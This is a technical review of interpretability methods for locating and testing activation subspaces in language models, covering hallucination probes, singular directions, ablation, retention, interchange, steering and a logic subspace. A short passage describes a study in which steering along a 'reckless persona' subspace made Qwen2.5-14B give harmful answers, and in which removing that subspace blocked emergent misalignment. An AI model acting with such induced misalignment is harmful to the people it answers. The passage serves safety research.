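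*HARP* (Hu, Tu and colleagues, 2025) used this decomposition to define a reasoning subspace. They argue that the final vector contains both the content of the next token and a record of the reasoning behind it, and that the unembedding passes on only the content. Any direction with a singular value of zero would therefore belong to reasoning. In practice, singular values are rarely zero, so they called the 95% of directions with the largest singular values "semantic" and the remaining 5% "reasoning".

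They then built a hallucination detector, which predicts whether an answer is wrong:

1. Generate ten answers to each question and label each one right or wrong by its similarity to a reference answer.
2. Project the activation at every answer token onto the "reasoning" directions. The best results came from 256 directions, out of 3,584 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B.
3. Train a small neural network to score each token from these 256 numbers, and take the highest score as the score for the whole answer.

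The AUROC figures below are percentages, and random guessing scores 50. For comparison, each column of the table includes the best result from six existing detectors.

| | NQ Open | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | TyDiQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 84.0 | 88.1 | 92.8 | 88.4 |
| Best rival, same model | 78.9 | 64.4 | 85.3 | 74.8 |
| HARP, Llama-3.1-8B | 89.4 | 88.5 | 92.9 | 86.6 |
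| Best rival, same model | 62.7 | 71.4 | 76.3 | 82.4 |

When Hu and colleagues picked singular directions at random instead of using the weakly read ones, scores on the first two datasets fell to between 59.5 and 75.8. So the weakly read directions evidently carry information about whether an answer is right.

This result doesn't show that the weakly read directions carry reasoning. The four datasets mostly test factual recall or reading comprehension, and predicting whether an answer is right is closer to validation. The test set also included every question for which all the generated answers were wrong, so the detector could have scored well partly by recognising questions that the model can't answer. A comparison with the 256 most strongly read directions would help show whether the detector's performance is related to how weakly the directions are read.

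Hu and colleagues offer two more pieces of evidence. First, activations in the last three layers of Qwen lie more in the "reasoning" subspace than those in the first three. But the comparison summarises each layer by the first component of PCA, computed without subtracting the mean. When the mean is large compared with the spread, that component points almost exactly along the mean, so the comparison may largely reflect what activations have in common across prompts. Second, removing the "reasoning" part of the final vector left the model's chosen tokens at the top of the ranking. This claim matters more, because the "reasoning" label depends on these directions having little effect on the output.

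### Weakly read directions and the output

Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, tested almost the same directions in ten open models (seven Pythia models, Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen3 models). Each model read 128-token extracts from web pages. Xu replaced the final vector's components along the bottom 5% of singular directions with their average over other documents, and compared this with changes of equal length in random subspaces of the same rank. The changes along the small singular directions moved the token scores less than the random changes did, as expected, but on average they changed the predicted probabilities several times more (3.5 times in Qwen3-8B). They changed which token was most probable in 25–48% of documents, compared with 10–29% for the random changes.

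The explanation lies in what a singular value measures. Let $\delta_t$ be the change in token $t$'s score, $p_t$ its probability and $V$ the size of the vocabulary. Ignoring any shift common to all tokens, the squared size of the change in scores is $D$, and for small changes the KL divergence between the old and new predictions is approximately $F$:

$$D = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{t<t'}(\delta_t-\delta_{t'})^2, \qquad F = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{t<t'}p_t\,p_{t'}(\delta_t-\delta_{t'})^2.$$

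$D$ weights every pair of tokens equally, and almost all pairs consist of tokens that the model would never produce in that context. $F$ gives almost all its weight to pairs of plausible tokens. Suppose a sentence about pouring milk could end in "cup" or "glass", each with a probability of 50%. Raising one score by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 gives $D = 0.02$ and $F = 0.005$. The same change to two very implausible tokens gives the same $D$, but $F$ is close to zero. A direction along which the vocabulary as a whole barely differs therefore has a small singular value, but it can still separate the two leading candidates.

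Xu found that the bottom 5% of directions often contained several times 5% of the difference between the top two tokens' unembedding rows. Xu also replaced the contents of these directions with those from a second document whose top token was the first document's runner-up. The effect looks like answer production, because in nine models the swap moved the first document's prediction towards the runner-up more than random swaps of the same length did. The result in Qwen3-8B was unclear.

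The effect varies across documents. Probabilities changed more than they did under the random changes in only 47–68% of documents, and a minority of documents account for most of the average increase in prediction error. These directions are also not the most important overall, since removing the top 5% of singular directions did at least as much damage in nine of the ten models. Xu examined only the final vector, not earlier layers.

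Xu then repeated the removal with HARP's own version of the directions in Llama-3.1-8B. The most probable token stayed first in 47% of documents, against 68% after random removals of equal length. The prompts and scoring differed from those of Hu and colleagues, who tested the tokens in a model's own answers, and those tokens may have been much more probable than the alternatives. Even so, weakly read directions can clearly still affect the output. They can also affect it indirectly. Anything written to these directions lengthens the vector, so the final rescaling shrinks everything else and the model becomes less confident. Xu held the rescaling fixed, so this indirect effect can't explain the main result.

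None of this affects HARP's detection scores, but the label "reasoning" isn't justified. The detector might be measuring how close the leading tokens were in probability, and a small gap would be a reasonable clue that an answer is wrong.

### Partition into nearly independent subspaces

Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, divide the whole residual stream using activations alone, whereas the methods so far start from a label, a token or the weights. They observe that many possible values exclude each other, as when the previous token can't be both "the" and "a". Values that never occur together can share a small subspace without interfering, but values that vary independently are better kept in perpendicular subspaces. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) gives some support for this. When each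 training token stood for a hidden combination of symbols from five independent alphabets, small transformers learned a separate, perpendicular subspace for each alphabet.

The method rotates the activations with a matrix $R$ and cuts the rotated coordinates into blocks. For each of $N$ activations and each block $s$, it finds the most similar other activation within that block, $n^*$, and adjusts $R$ to make the average distance small:

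$$\min_R\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_s\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathrm{dist}\big(\hat h_n^{(s)}, \hat h_{n^*}^{(s)}\big), \qquad \hat h_n = R h_n.$$

If a block holds one variable, its activations cluster around that variable's possible values, so neighbouring activations are close together. If a block mixes parts of two variables, its activations spread out across the many combinations of their values. During training, the method also merges any two blocks that still share a lot of information.

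Huang and Hahn tested the partition on five pieces of information that GPT-2 Small is known to use, such as the previous token and the position of a sentence's subject. They interchanged one block at a time and used the Gini coefficient to measure how concentrated the effects were (0 if all blocks have equal effects, near 1 if one block has nearly all the effect). The partition averaged 0.71, compared with 0.56 for subspaces built from sparse-autoencoder features, 0.38 and 0.32 for two versions of PCA, and 0.21 for a random rotation. They chose the method's settings by performance on these same tests, so 0.71 is probably somewhat inflated.

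They also examined layer 11 of 28 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, using prompts that contained false statements, such as the claim that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature. Interchanging one 256-dimensional block disrupted the model's use of its stored knowledge ("Physics") but not its copying from the prompt ("Literature"). Interchanging a 64-dimensional block disrupted copying but not the use of stored knowledge. This is close to a double dissociation, but the layer is in the middle of the model, not among the late layers.

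However, independence is a problematic criterion for separating the three jobs in this report. If the model always has to write 1 for a correct proposal and 2 for an incorrect one, the verdict and the digit are perfectly dependent, and the method is likely to put them in one block. Reversing the instructions in half the prompts removes that dependence. The blocks in these experiments also had at least 32 dimensions, far more than are necessary to represent a yes-or-no verdict. A single global partition may also be the wrong model. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) instead divides the activations into local regions, each with its own few directions of variation.

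### Hierarchy probes and their controls

In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) combined PCA and probes to look for a structure used in reasoning. They gave models a small tree of numbered nodes and asked for the shortest path between some of them. They took the activations at the nodes in the model's final answer and reduced each one to its first 10 principal components, $x$. They then trained a matrix $B$ so that $\lVert Bx_i - Bx_j\rVert$ matched the number of steps between nodes $i$ and $j$, and a separate linear probe to predict a node's depth in the tree. Five dimensions for distance and one for depth gave a subspace of rank 6.

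In a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, the probes outperformed versions with shuffled nodes, most clearly around layers 25 to 35 of 48. Probes trained on five separate parts of the data found similar subspaces, but some similarity is expected by chance, because two random five-dimensional subspaces of the same 10 dimensions overlap by half on average.

Removing the rank-6 subspace at layer 31 greatly reduced accuracy, but removing the first six principal components of the model's written reasoning reduced it about as much, and removing the first six components at the node tokens reduced it slightly more. So the subspace matters, but the ablation doesn't show that it matters because it encodes the tree. If the only control had been a random subspace, the effect would have looked much more specific to the rank-6 subspace. Six random directions out of several thousand contain almost none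 of the variance, whereas the probes could choose only among the ten directions with the most. A random rank-6 subspace within those ten would be a fairer control.

Removing the distance subspace lowered the reasoning model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems by 5.5 percentage points, compared with 2.7 for a random subspace of the same rank. On a set of questions about common ancestors in trees, removing the distance subspace made 16 of 33 right answers wrong (compared with 9 for the random subspace) but also corrected 16 wrong ones, so overall accuracy didn't change.

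### Choices to record

A report should state whether the analysis centred the activations by subtracting their mean, and which prompts it used to compute that mean. For an unembedding decomposition, it should also state whether the analysis subtracted the average row. Doing so leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged but can alter the singular directions. Without this subtraction and the accompanying adjustment for the final rescaling, Xu's result in Pythia-70M reversed, and the small singular directions had 0.71 times the effect of random ones. The report should also mention any unusually large coordinates, since Belrose and colleagues found that two of them dominate the variance in Pythia 12B from layer 4 onwards.

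Researchers who report a subspace's rank, the number of directions it contains, should also report results for other ranks. When Dawes and colleagues kept 50 principal components instead of 10, their probes became more accurate, but removing the resulting subspace affected the model's output much less. Choosing the rank by probe accuracy alone would have favored the 50-component subspace, which was the worse candidate for an intervention.

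PCA, probes and independence-based partitions all depend on which features vary across the prompts and which vary together, so the choice of prompts and their proportions is part of the method. Interpreting a decomposition of the weights also requires prompts. After eight tokens of computer code, the bottom 5% of directions accounted for 18–45% of the difference between the top two tokens in the Pythia models, but 4–7% in the Llama and Qwen models.

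These methods read activations at different token positions. HARP takes the highest score over all the tokens of an answer, Dawes and colleagues use the node tokens in a written path, and Xu uses the last token of an extract. The first two read activations after the model has begun to answer, when its input includes its own earlier output. A subspace found in those activations may not exist at the end of the prompt.

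**Held-out data.** Fitting the subspace, choosing settings such as the layer and rank, and measuring the result should each use a separate set of prompts. Dawes and colleagues acknowledge that they picked the best layer for each model without a separate set, which biases their scores upward. Related prompts should also stay in the same set. If "the desk is cool" appears in the training set with 1/2 labels and in the test set with A/B labels, a probe can do well by recognising that the prompt is about the desk.

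## Testing a subspace by removing, keeping or swapping its contents

Researchers use four main edits to test whether a model uses a candidate subspace. In the table below, $h$ is the activation, $m$ is a reference activation (usually a mean over many tokens), and the columns of $U$ are an orthonormal basis of the subspace. The examples use $h = (3, 1, 2)$ and $m = (1, 1, 0)$, with the first axis as the subspace. Interchange also needs the activation $s$ from another prompt, here $(-1, 4, 0)$. Steering needs a direction $v$, here the first axis, and a strength $\alpha$, here 2.

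| Edit | New activation | Example | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | $m + UU^\top(h-m)$ | $(3, 1, 0)$ | Sufficiency: the model can do the task with only the subspace's contents |
| Ablation | $m + (I-UU^\top)(h-m)$ | $(1, 1, 2)$ | Necessity: the model fails the task without them |
| Interchange | $h + UU^\top(s-h)$ | $(-1, 1, 2)$ | Control of a variable: the output changes as if one fact about the prompt had changed |
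| Steering | $h + \alpha v$ | $(5, 1, 2)$ | Influence: pushing along the direction changes the output |

### Retention and ablation

In the example, $h$ differs from the mean by $(2, 0, 2)$. Retention keeps the difference along the first axis and resets the other entries to the mean, so the last entry drops from 2 to 0. Ablation resets only the first entry to the mean, so it drops from 3 to 1 and the last entry stays at 2.

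Keeping only a subspace after layer 22 of 36 can show that it carries enough information for the later layers to produce the right answer. It can't show that the model worked out the answer there, because every layer before the edit ran normally. In the last layers, even a subspace with no logic in it can pass this test. For example, if the answer is always 1 or 2, about two directions should be enough, one that raises both digits above all other tokens and one that favours one digit over the other.

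A subspace can also pass one test and fail the other. If the model holds a second copy of the information elsewhere, retention will succeed but ablation may have no effect. If the task needs two pieces of information and the subspace carries only one, ablation will ruin performance but retention will fail. Later layers can also compensate for an ablation, as a later section discusses. When both tests succeed, they establish only an average effect on the prompts tested. Joshi and colleagues point out, for example, that a layer edit that changes how often a model refuses harmful requests may still fail on new jailbreaks.

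### Interchange

Interchange replaces a subspace's contents in the model's run on one prompt (the base) with those from its run on another (the source). Ablation can only show that something the task needs was removed, but with interchange researchers can predict a specific new answer, which makes it better for distinguishing a verdict from an output label.

Suppose the base prompt contains a correct proposal about the desk's colour and the instruction that 1 means correct, so the model answers 1. The source prompts reverse the instruction, so that 1 means incorrect.

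| Source proposal | Source answer | New base answer if the subspace carries the verdict | New base answer if it carries the digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Correct | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The two hypotheses predict opposite answers in both rows, whereas ablating either subspace would only lower accuracy. The test assumes that the model applies the base prompt's instruction after the layer where the swap happens.

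### Distributed alignment search

Interchange requires a subspace to swap. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, learns one:

1. Write down a causal model of the task, meaning a set of named variables and rules for how they determine the answer.
2. Choose pairs of base and source inputs. For each pair, work out what the causal model would answer if one variable took its value from the source and everything else stayed the same.
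3. Freeze the network and use gradient descent to find a rotation of its activations such that swapping a fixed number of the rotated coordinates produces those answers.
4. Test the rotation on new pairs. The share of swaps that give the predicted answer is the interchange intervention accuracy.

Geiger and colleagues use a tiny network that checks whether two inputs are both 1 to show why a rotation can be needed. Its hidden units are $h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2$ and $h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2$, which is the input rotated by 20 degrees, and it answers "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1.8. For the input $(0, 1)$ the sum is 0.60, so the answer is "false". If $h_1$ held the value of $x_1$, copying it from a run on $(1, 1)$ would change the answer to "true", but the sum rises only to 1.54 and the answer stays "false". Rotating the hidden units back by 20 degrees gives a coordinate equal to $x_1$. Copying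 that coordinate from the run on $(1, 1)$ instead raises the sum to 1.88, and the answer becomes "true".

They then trained a small network to decide whether two pairs of objects match, meaning that the objects within each pair are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. DAS found subspaces in the network's first layer for "the left pair is equal" and "the right pair is equal" with up to 100% accuracy on the training pairs. Searching over groups of neurons reached at most 60%.

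A subspace can score perfectly for a variable even if it holds only the inputs from which that variable is computed. Geiger and colleagues studied BERT, an older language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence entails another. A subspace after layer 9 of 12 scored 100% for the variable "this word entails that word" (as "dog" entails "mammal"). But a second rotation, learned within this subspace, split it almost perfectly into parts that carried the identities of the two words. The equality subspaces did not split in this way. The same check would be valuable for validation, because a subspace that seems to carry the verdict on the desk's colour might instead hold the inferred and proposed colours separately, leaving later layers to compare them.

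DAS can also find structure that training didn't create. Geiger and colleagues ran it on untrained networks that performed at chance, and DAS's accuracy rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. The random-weights control for probes is therefore useful for DAS too. With DAS, researchers must also choose the subspace's size by hand. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes Boundless DAS, a version that learns the size, and applies it to Alpaca, an instruction-tuned model. Kean and Boix-Adsera's MVS method, which the next section covers, needs no causal model because it looks for a subspace that preserves the model's existing outputs.

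### Steering

Steering adds a vector to the activation and leaves everything else in place. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on identical answers after a prompt that described the speaker as either reckless or careful, and derived a subspace from the differences in activations. Adding vectors from this subspace made the model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The rate of harmful answers grew with the strength of the vector and reached 45.4%, while a random vector of the same length had no such effect.

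Nadaf describes this as evidence of sufficiency, but it is weaker evidence than retention provides, because the rest of the activation is still present and can contribute to the output. Steering can also push an activation to values that the model never produces. Near the last layer, adding the unembedding row for "2" minus the row for "1" will favour "2" whatever the model normally does with that direction, so the effect doesn't show that the model normally uses it. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, found directions inside attention heads and MLPs that shift the prediction between "he" and "she" when scaled. They also found that the activation along these directions varies systematically with the context, which suggests that the model does use them.

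Nadaf also removed the persona subspace throughout a fine-tuning run that normally makes the model broadly misaligned. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, and removing a random subspace of the same rank changed nothing. Removing the persona subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so the subspace was necessary for the broad misalignment but not specific to it.

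### What to put in the subspace's place

Ablation has to leave something behind, and the usual options are zero, a mean, or a value resampled from another input. In the example, zero replacement would turn the ablated activation from $(1, 1, 2)$ into $(0, 1, 2)$ and the retained one from $(3, 1, 0)$ into $(3, 0, 0)$. Rearranging the formulas shows which part of the reference matters:

$$\text{ablation} = (I-UU^\top)h + UU^\top m, \qquad \text{retention} = UU^\top h + (I-UU^\top)m.$$

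Ablating a rank-2 subspace of Qwen3-8B replaces 2 dimensions with values from the reference, while retaining only that subspace replaces the other 4,094. The choice of reference should therefore matter much more for retention.

*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) found this pattern with individual MLP neurons and attention channels in a 12-layer model of the same design as GPT-2 Small. Replacing the components behind a prediction with zeros changed that prediction in 81% of cases, compared with 74% for mean values and 75% for resampled values. Keeping only those components and replacing the rest preserved the prediction in 33%, 5% and 3% of cases, respectively. Zeros probably work best because most of what the model writes at a position counts against the predicted token, and replacing it with zeros removes that effect.

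Zero and mean replacement give similar results when the mean is close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares the accuracy drops from the two methods when ablating units in seven models. The correlation between the drops was at least 0.988 in five models whose mean activations were near zero, but 0.541 in GPT-2, whose means often were not. As *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains, zero replacement removes both a component's average contribution and its variation between inputs, while mean replacement removes only the variation. Mean replacement is usually the better choice for testing whether the model uses a particular verdict, because that test concerns the variation.

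The text used to compute the mean also matters. Kean and Boix-Adsera average over a neutral corpus that doesn't overlap with their tasks, so under retention the subspace must encode both that the answer should be a digit and which digit it is. A mean over prompts with the same format would already encode that the answer should be a digit, so an even smaller subspace might pass the test.

### Where, when and how to measure

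If researchers ablate a subspace only at the last token, later attention steps may recover the same information from earlier tokens. Ablating it at every token prevents this but doesn't show which position mattered. Researchers must also choose which layers to ablate. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes an ablation that removes one direction, found at layer 40, after each of a model's 80 layers, because later layers could otherwise write it back. In two sets of 50 responses, this stopped a behaviour called "derailing" in 14 responses in the first set and 18 in the second, and started it in 2 and 0 respectively. Removing a random direction changed the wording of most responses but left the behaviour in place, so the control was strong enough to affect the model.

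With longer answers, researchers can apply an edit once, while the model reads the prompt, or repeat it at every generated token. Editing one pass and scoring one token measures only the immediate effect. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, made persistent edits during generation, using subspaces defined by their relation to the unembedding row of the predicted token. Guda excluded that row's direction, then grouped the few remaining directions that varied most between prompts, and the next few after those. Disrupting the first group changed the output immediately and often changed the kind of task the model seemed to be doing. Disrupting the second group changed the output only several tokens later, so researchers who scored one token could easily dismiss that group as irrelevant.

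Accuracy can hide large effects as well. If the score for the right answer, "1", exceeds the score for "2" by 8 and an ablation reduces the gap to 2, the probability of "1" relative to "2" drops from 99.97% to 88%, but accuracy stays at 100%. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) recommends measuring the log-probability of the right answer for this reason. A measure over the whole output distribution also detects damage to the predictions for other tokens. To check ordinary language ability, Kean and Boix-Adsera computed the KL divergence between the edited and intact models' predictions over a passage of more than 90 words.

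It is also worth checking that the code edits the right thing. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* describes the natural mistake of zeroing one head's channels after the attention step has mixed the heads together. The resulting estimates of each head's importance had a correlation of only 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two top-five lists shared no heads.

### Double dissociation

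Suppose that ablating a subspace ruins a model's performance on logic but leaves factual recall intact. The model might use the subspace for logic, or logic might be the more fragile task. The second explanation becomes much less likely if another edit ruins factual recall but leaves logic intact, because logic can't be both more and less fragile than recall. This pair of results is called a double dissociation. The idea comes from neuroscience, where researchers compare patients with damage to different brain regions.

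Han and colleagues' results from replacing the activations of each task's most important neurons, broken down by domain, show what to look for.

| Domain of the replaced neurons | Average accuracy drop, other tasks in the domain | Average accuracy drop, tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
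| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Removing a domain's neurons also hurt performance on that domain's tasks far more than removing another domain's neurons did. In their written answers, models without the language neurons made grammatical mistakes but mostly reasoned correctly, while models without the physical reasoning neurons wrote grammatical sentences with wrong conclusions. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where removing the domain's own neurons had only a small effect.

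Kean and Boix-Adsera's logic subspace also comes close to a double dissociation. Ablating it harms logic and largely spares several other tasks, while keeping only that subspace does the opposite. But in Qwen3-8B, keeping only the logic subspace means ablating 4,094 of 4,096 dimensions. The second result therefore shows that the other tasks need something outside the logic subspace, but not that any of them has a compact subspace of its own.

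Ablating subspaces can produce a double dissociation, in which each of two ablations impairs one task and spares the other, even when ablating groups of neurons doesn't. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* tests this in small recurrent networks trained on several tasks, including responding in the direction opposite a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. It scores each pair of ablations with an index that rises with selective damage and falls with collateral damage. In networks that use the tanh function, groups of neurons scored 0.00 on these two tasks, perpendicular subspaces 0.37, and subspaces at other angles 0.47. The paper's language-model experiments measure only which sentences lie close together in each subspace, so they don't establish a double dissociation in behaviour.

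The eight-condition design already contains a suitable pair of tasks for reasoning and the choice of digit. One task uses inference prompts with A/B labels, and the other uses prompts that state the colour and have 1/2 labels.

### Controls

The usual control for an ablation is to remove a random subspace of the same rank, but this sometimes does more harm than removing the subspace being tested. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports that removing the directions used by probes for nesting depth and distance had a negligible effect on small models, while removing random directions of equal rank had a much larger effect at low ranks. When the experimenters removed the probe directions only from the vectors that determine where attention goes, attention to the most recent unclosed bracket fell sharply. The model evidently used these directions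 in a way that the broader ablation didn't reveal.

More often, the random control is too weak, as it would have been for the tree subspace that Dawes and colleagues studied. A PCA subspace of equal rank is a stronger control because no other subspace of that rank removes more variance. It helps to report both the rank of each edit and how much of the activation it removes.

If removing a set of components does more damage than removing a random set, that doesn't show the set is specific to a task either. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) identified the attention heads and MLP blocks that mattered most for each of six tasks in five models. Removing a task's set usually did more damage to that task than removing a random set of the same size. But removing a different task's set did almost as much damage as removing the task's own set, mainly because the sets shared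 many MLP blocks. The average difference was 0.7 percentage points with one method of finding the sets and 5.4 with another. When Li and Subramani used individual neurons instead, the damage was much more specific, but only about 4% of the neurons that mattered for a typical example were also in the set for its task.

A good experiment therefore runs each ablation on unrelated tasks too, and tests the original task with the subspaces found for those unrelated tasks removed. The unrelated tasks should use the same response labels as the original task. Repeating one of them with new labels, as in Kean and Boix-Adsera's A/B test, shows whether the damage depends on the label or the question.

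### Variance, information and behaviour in language subspaces

Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, show how far different kinds of evidence can diverge. They studied an existing proposal that suppressing a "language subspace" in the middle layers helps models reason better in many languages. They used mathematics problems in eleven languages and four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They found the subspaces in two ways, one using the differences between the average activations for each language and the other applying PCA to the differences between translations of the same problem.

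They first measured how much of the change in activation from one translation to another lay inside each subspace. In the middle layers, where this share was lowest, rank-10 subspaces captured 24–46% of it on problems not used to find them, far more than a random subspace would. But ordinary PCA, which used no information about language, did slightly better than the language averages in two of the four models.

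Punglia and colleagues then removed the subspaces and tried to identify the language with linear probes. When the subspace came from the language averages, the accuracy of probes trained on the original activations fell from 100% to 24–36% in three models, but only to 95% in the fourth. New probes trained on the edited activations were more than 99.7% accurate in every setting. The edit had removed the directions that the old probes relied on but left plenty of information about the language elsewhere. Removing ordinary PCA directions disrupted the old probes about as much.

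Finally, they tested 37 versions of the edit on Qwen2.5-7B. The standard version suppressed the subspace in layers 10–19 of 28 (numbered from 0) and amplified it in layers 20–27. They applied the edits only while the model processed the prompt. They recorded whether each answer was correct, in the language of the problem, or both.

| Edit | Correct | In the right language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
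| None | 62.80% | 99.82% | 62.62% |
| Rank 10, half strength | 65.75% | 80.58% | 53.82% |
| Rank 1, full strength | 64.47% | 99.31% | 64.22% |

The rank-10 edit gave the highest accuracy, but nearly a fifth of its answers were no longer in the right language, and on the stricter measure it did considerably worse than the unedited model. The rank-1 edit did best on that measure, with a gain of 1.6 percentage points, but Punglia and colleagues chose it using the same problems on which they report the gain, so the result needs to be confirmed on new ones. The limit of 512 tokens per answer also cut off 79% of the unedited model's answers in Telugu. An edit that moved some answers into a language that needs fewer tokens could therefore raise accuracy simply because more answers would finish within the limit.

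Punglia and colleagues also got similar gains without editing activations, by leaving each problem in its own language but putting the worked examples and the answer cue in Chinese. Qwen2.5's accuracy in nine other languages rose by 3.4 percentage points, while the share of answers in the right language fell by 95 points. The rank-10 edit may likewise have raised accuracy by moving the model towards answering in a language it handles better, so its gains are weak evidence that language information had been interfering with reasoning.

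## Isolating reasoning: the case of logical inference

Kean and Boix-Adsera used retention and ablation to look for a subspace specific to one kind of reasoning, judging whether a conclusion follows from an "if-then" rule. Their results, from September 2026, are the best evidence so far that a small part of a model's activations can matter for logic and little else. It is less clear whether that part helps compute the answer or only carries it after earlier layers have computed it.

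### The minimal viable subspace method

A minimal viable subspace (MVS) is the lowest-rank subspace found at a layer that preserves a task when everything outside it is removed. To find one, Kean and Boix-Adsera fix a layer and a rank, choose a starting basis $U$, and apply retention after that layer at every token position. The later layers then run as usual. Gradient descent adjusts $U$, but not the model's weights, to minimise

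$$\mathcal{L}(U) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,p_{U}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big],$$

where $p$ is the intact model's prediction at the last token of prompt $x$ and $p_U$ is the prediction with only the subspace kept. The target is the model's own output, so the search needs no correct answers, and a perfect subspace would reproduce the model's mistakes too. They repeated the search at several ranks and 15 depths in each model, then measured accuracy on new prompts.

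The rank Kean and Boix-Adsera report is an upper bound, because the search can miss a smaller solution, and a failed search is therefore weak evidence that no subspace of that rank exists. The search often got stuck at a loss near 0.69 (ln 2), the expected value when the intact model puts nearly all its probability on one digit and the edited model gives both digits equal probability. Starting from directions with high variance usually helped. In Qwen3-8B, though, a single coordinate carries 99.98% of the variance from layer 6 onwards, and the search kept failing at layers 6–14. When they fixed two coordinates inside the subspace and learned only the rest, the loss at layer 6 fell from about 0.67 to 0.0034.

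The ablation test removed the subspace $U$ that the retention search had found, without a new search. This makes the ablation results more persuasive, because $U$ was not trained to damage logic when removed or to spare other tasks.

### The arguments and the control tasks

Each item has a rule, a second premise and a conclusion, and the model answers 1 for valid or 2 for invalid. With the rule "if the desk is cool, then it is pink", the four basic forms are:

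| Form | Second premise | Conclusion | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | The desk is cool | The desk is pink | Yes |
| Denying the antecedent | The desk is not cool | The desk is not pink | No |
| Affirming the consequent | The desk is pink | The desk is cool | No |
| Modus tollens | The desk is not pink | The desk is not cool | Yes |

Each form also has a version with a negated rule ("then it is not pink"), which makes eight forms. Combining these with the different contents, phrasings and vocabularies gives 10,752 items. Kean and Boix-Adsera dropped 32 in which a noun and a verb shared a stem, leaving 10,720.

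The design rules out some shortcuts. Arguments whose second premise is about the "if" part are valid half the time, and so are arguments whose second premise denies something. The model has to use both facts together, which part the premise is about and whether it affirms or denies that part, to get the answer.

The training set for the subspaces used English words in 11 of the 14 phrasings. Each of the three test sets had 256 items. The first used new contents, the second used the three remaining phrasings (one of which describes sets and subsets), and the third used pronounceable nonwords. The models were Qwen3-8B, with 36 layers, and Gemma-4-12B, with 48. Both ran with thinking mode off, so they answered without writing out their reasoning.

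The control tasks included recalling which of two words had appeared in a list, telling an English sentence from a string of nonwords, naming the ink colour of a colour word (the Stroop task), one-digit multiplication, and MMLU questions cut down to two options. Most tasks called for an answer of "1" or "2". The intact Qwen scored only 54% on a matrix puzzle, so that task is uninformative for Qwen.

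Three of the 59 sources in the MMLU control are about logic, and Kean and Boix-Adsera kept them out of all training as a test of generalisation. If accuracy on those three fell from 80% to 50%, the overall average would drop by only about 1.5 percentage points. Separate scores for the three would show whether the subspace matters for logic questions that don't ask for a verdict of valid or invalid.

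### What removing and keeping the subspace did

The rank needed to preserve logic generally fell with depth. Kean and Boix-Adsera highlight a rank-2 subspace after layer 22 of 36 in Qwen and a rank-1 subspace after layer 21 of 48 in Gemma, slightly before that model's midpoint. Removing these subspaces cut the two models' average accuracy on the three sets of syllogisms from 97–99% to 50–51%. It hardly changed their performance on MMLU, word recall, the Stroop task and multiplication, or their predictions for ordinary text.

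Keeping only the subspace had the opposite effect. Accuracy on the syllogisms stayed at 96–99%, while accuracy on the control tasks fell to chance or below. Scores can fall below chance because any answer other than the permitted labels counts as wrong. Similar results for nonwords and unseen phrasings show that the effect doesn't depend on particular words or on one way of stating a rule.

The exception was PrOntoQA, the multi-step deduction test whose earlier version contained a shortcut. In a typical item, the model must decide whether Hannah is a snick from premises such as "All blints are snicks" and "Hannah is a blint", mixed with irrelevant ones. Removing the subspace affected performance, and so did keeping only the subspace. Keeping it should have preserved performance if it served deduction in general, and removing it should have done no harm if it served only the syllogisms.

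A mixed result is understandable, since PrOntoQA questions need up to three reasoning steps and end in a true-or-false judgement. The subspace might carry the judgement but not all the steps. Qwen's result is also less informative than Gemma's. Gemma gets 98.9% when intact, but Qwen gets 73.6%, so an intervention can lower Qwen's accuracy by at most 23.6 percentage points before it reaches chance.

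### The subspace at the last layer

Kean and Boix-Adsera trained another logic subspace at the last layer they tested in Qwen, using the same method and syllogisms. Removing this subspace reduced accuracy on MMLU questions with 1/2 answers from 80.5% to 0%, but did not reduce accuracy on the same questions with A/B answers, where the intact model scores 79.9%.

The correct option was randomly 1 or 2, so a model that always wrote the same digit would get about half the questions right. Since Qwen scored 0%, it must have almost entirely stopped answering with a digit. The last-layer subspace therefore seems to encode both the choice of digit and the requirement that the answer be a digit. By contrast, removing the layer-22 subspace left syllogism accuracy near 50%, which suggests that the model still answered with a digit but could no longer select the correct one.

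The training objective rewards a subspace only for preserving the next-token prediction, so an MVS search near the end of the model is likely to find answer production for any task with fixed labels.

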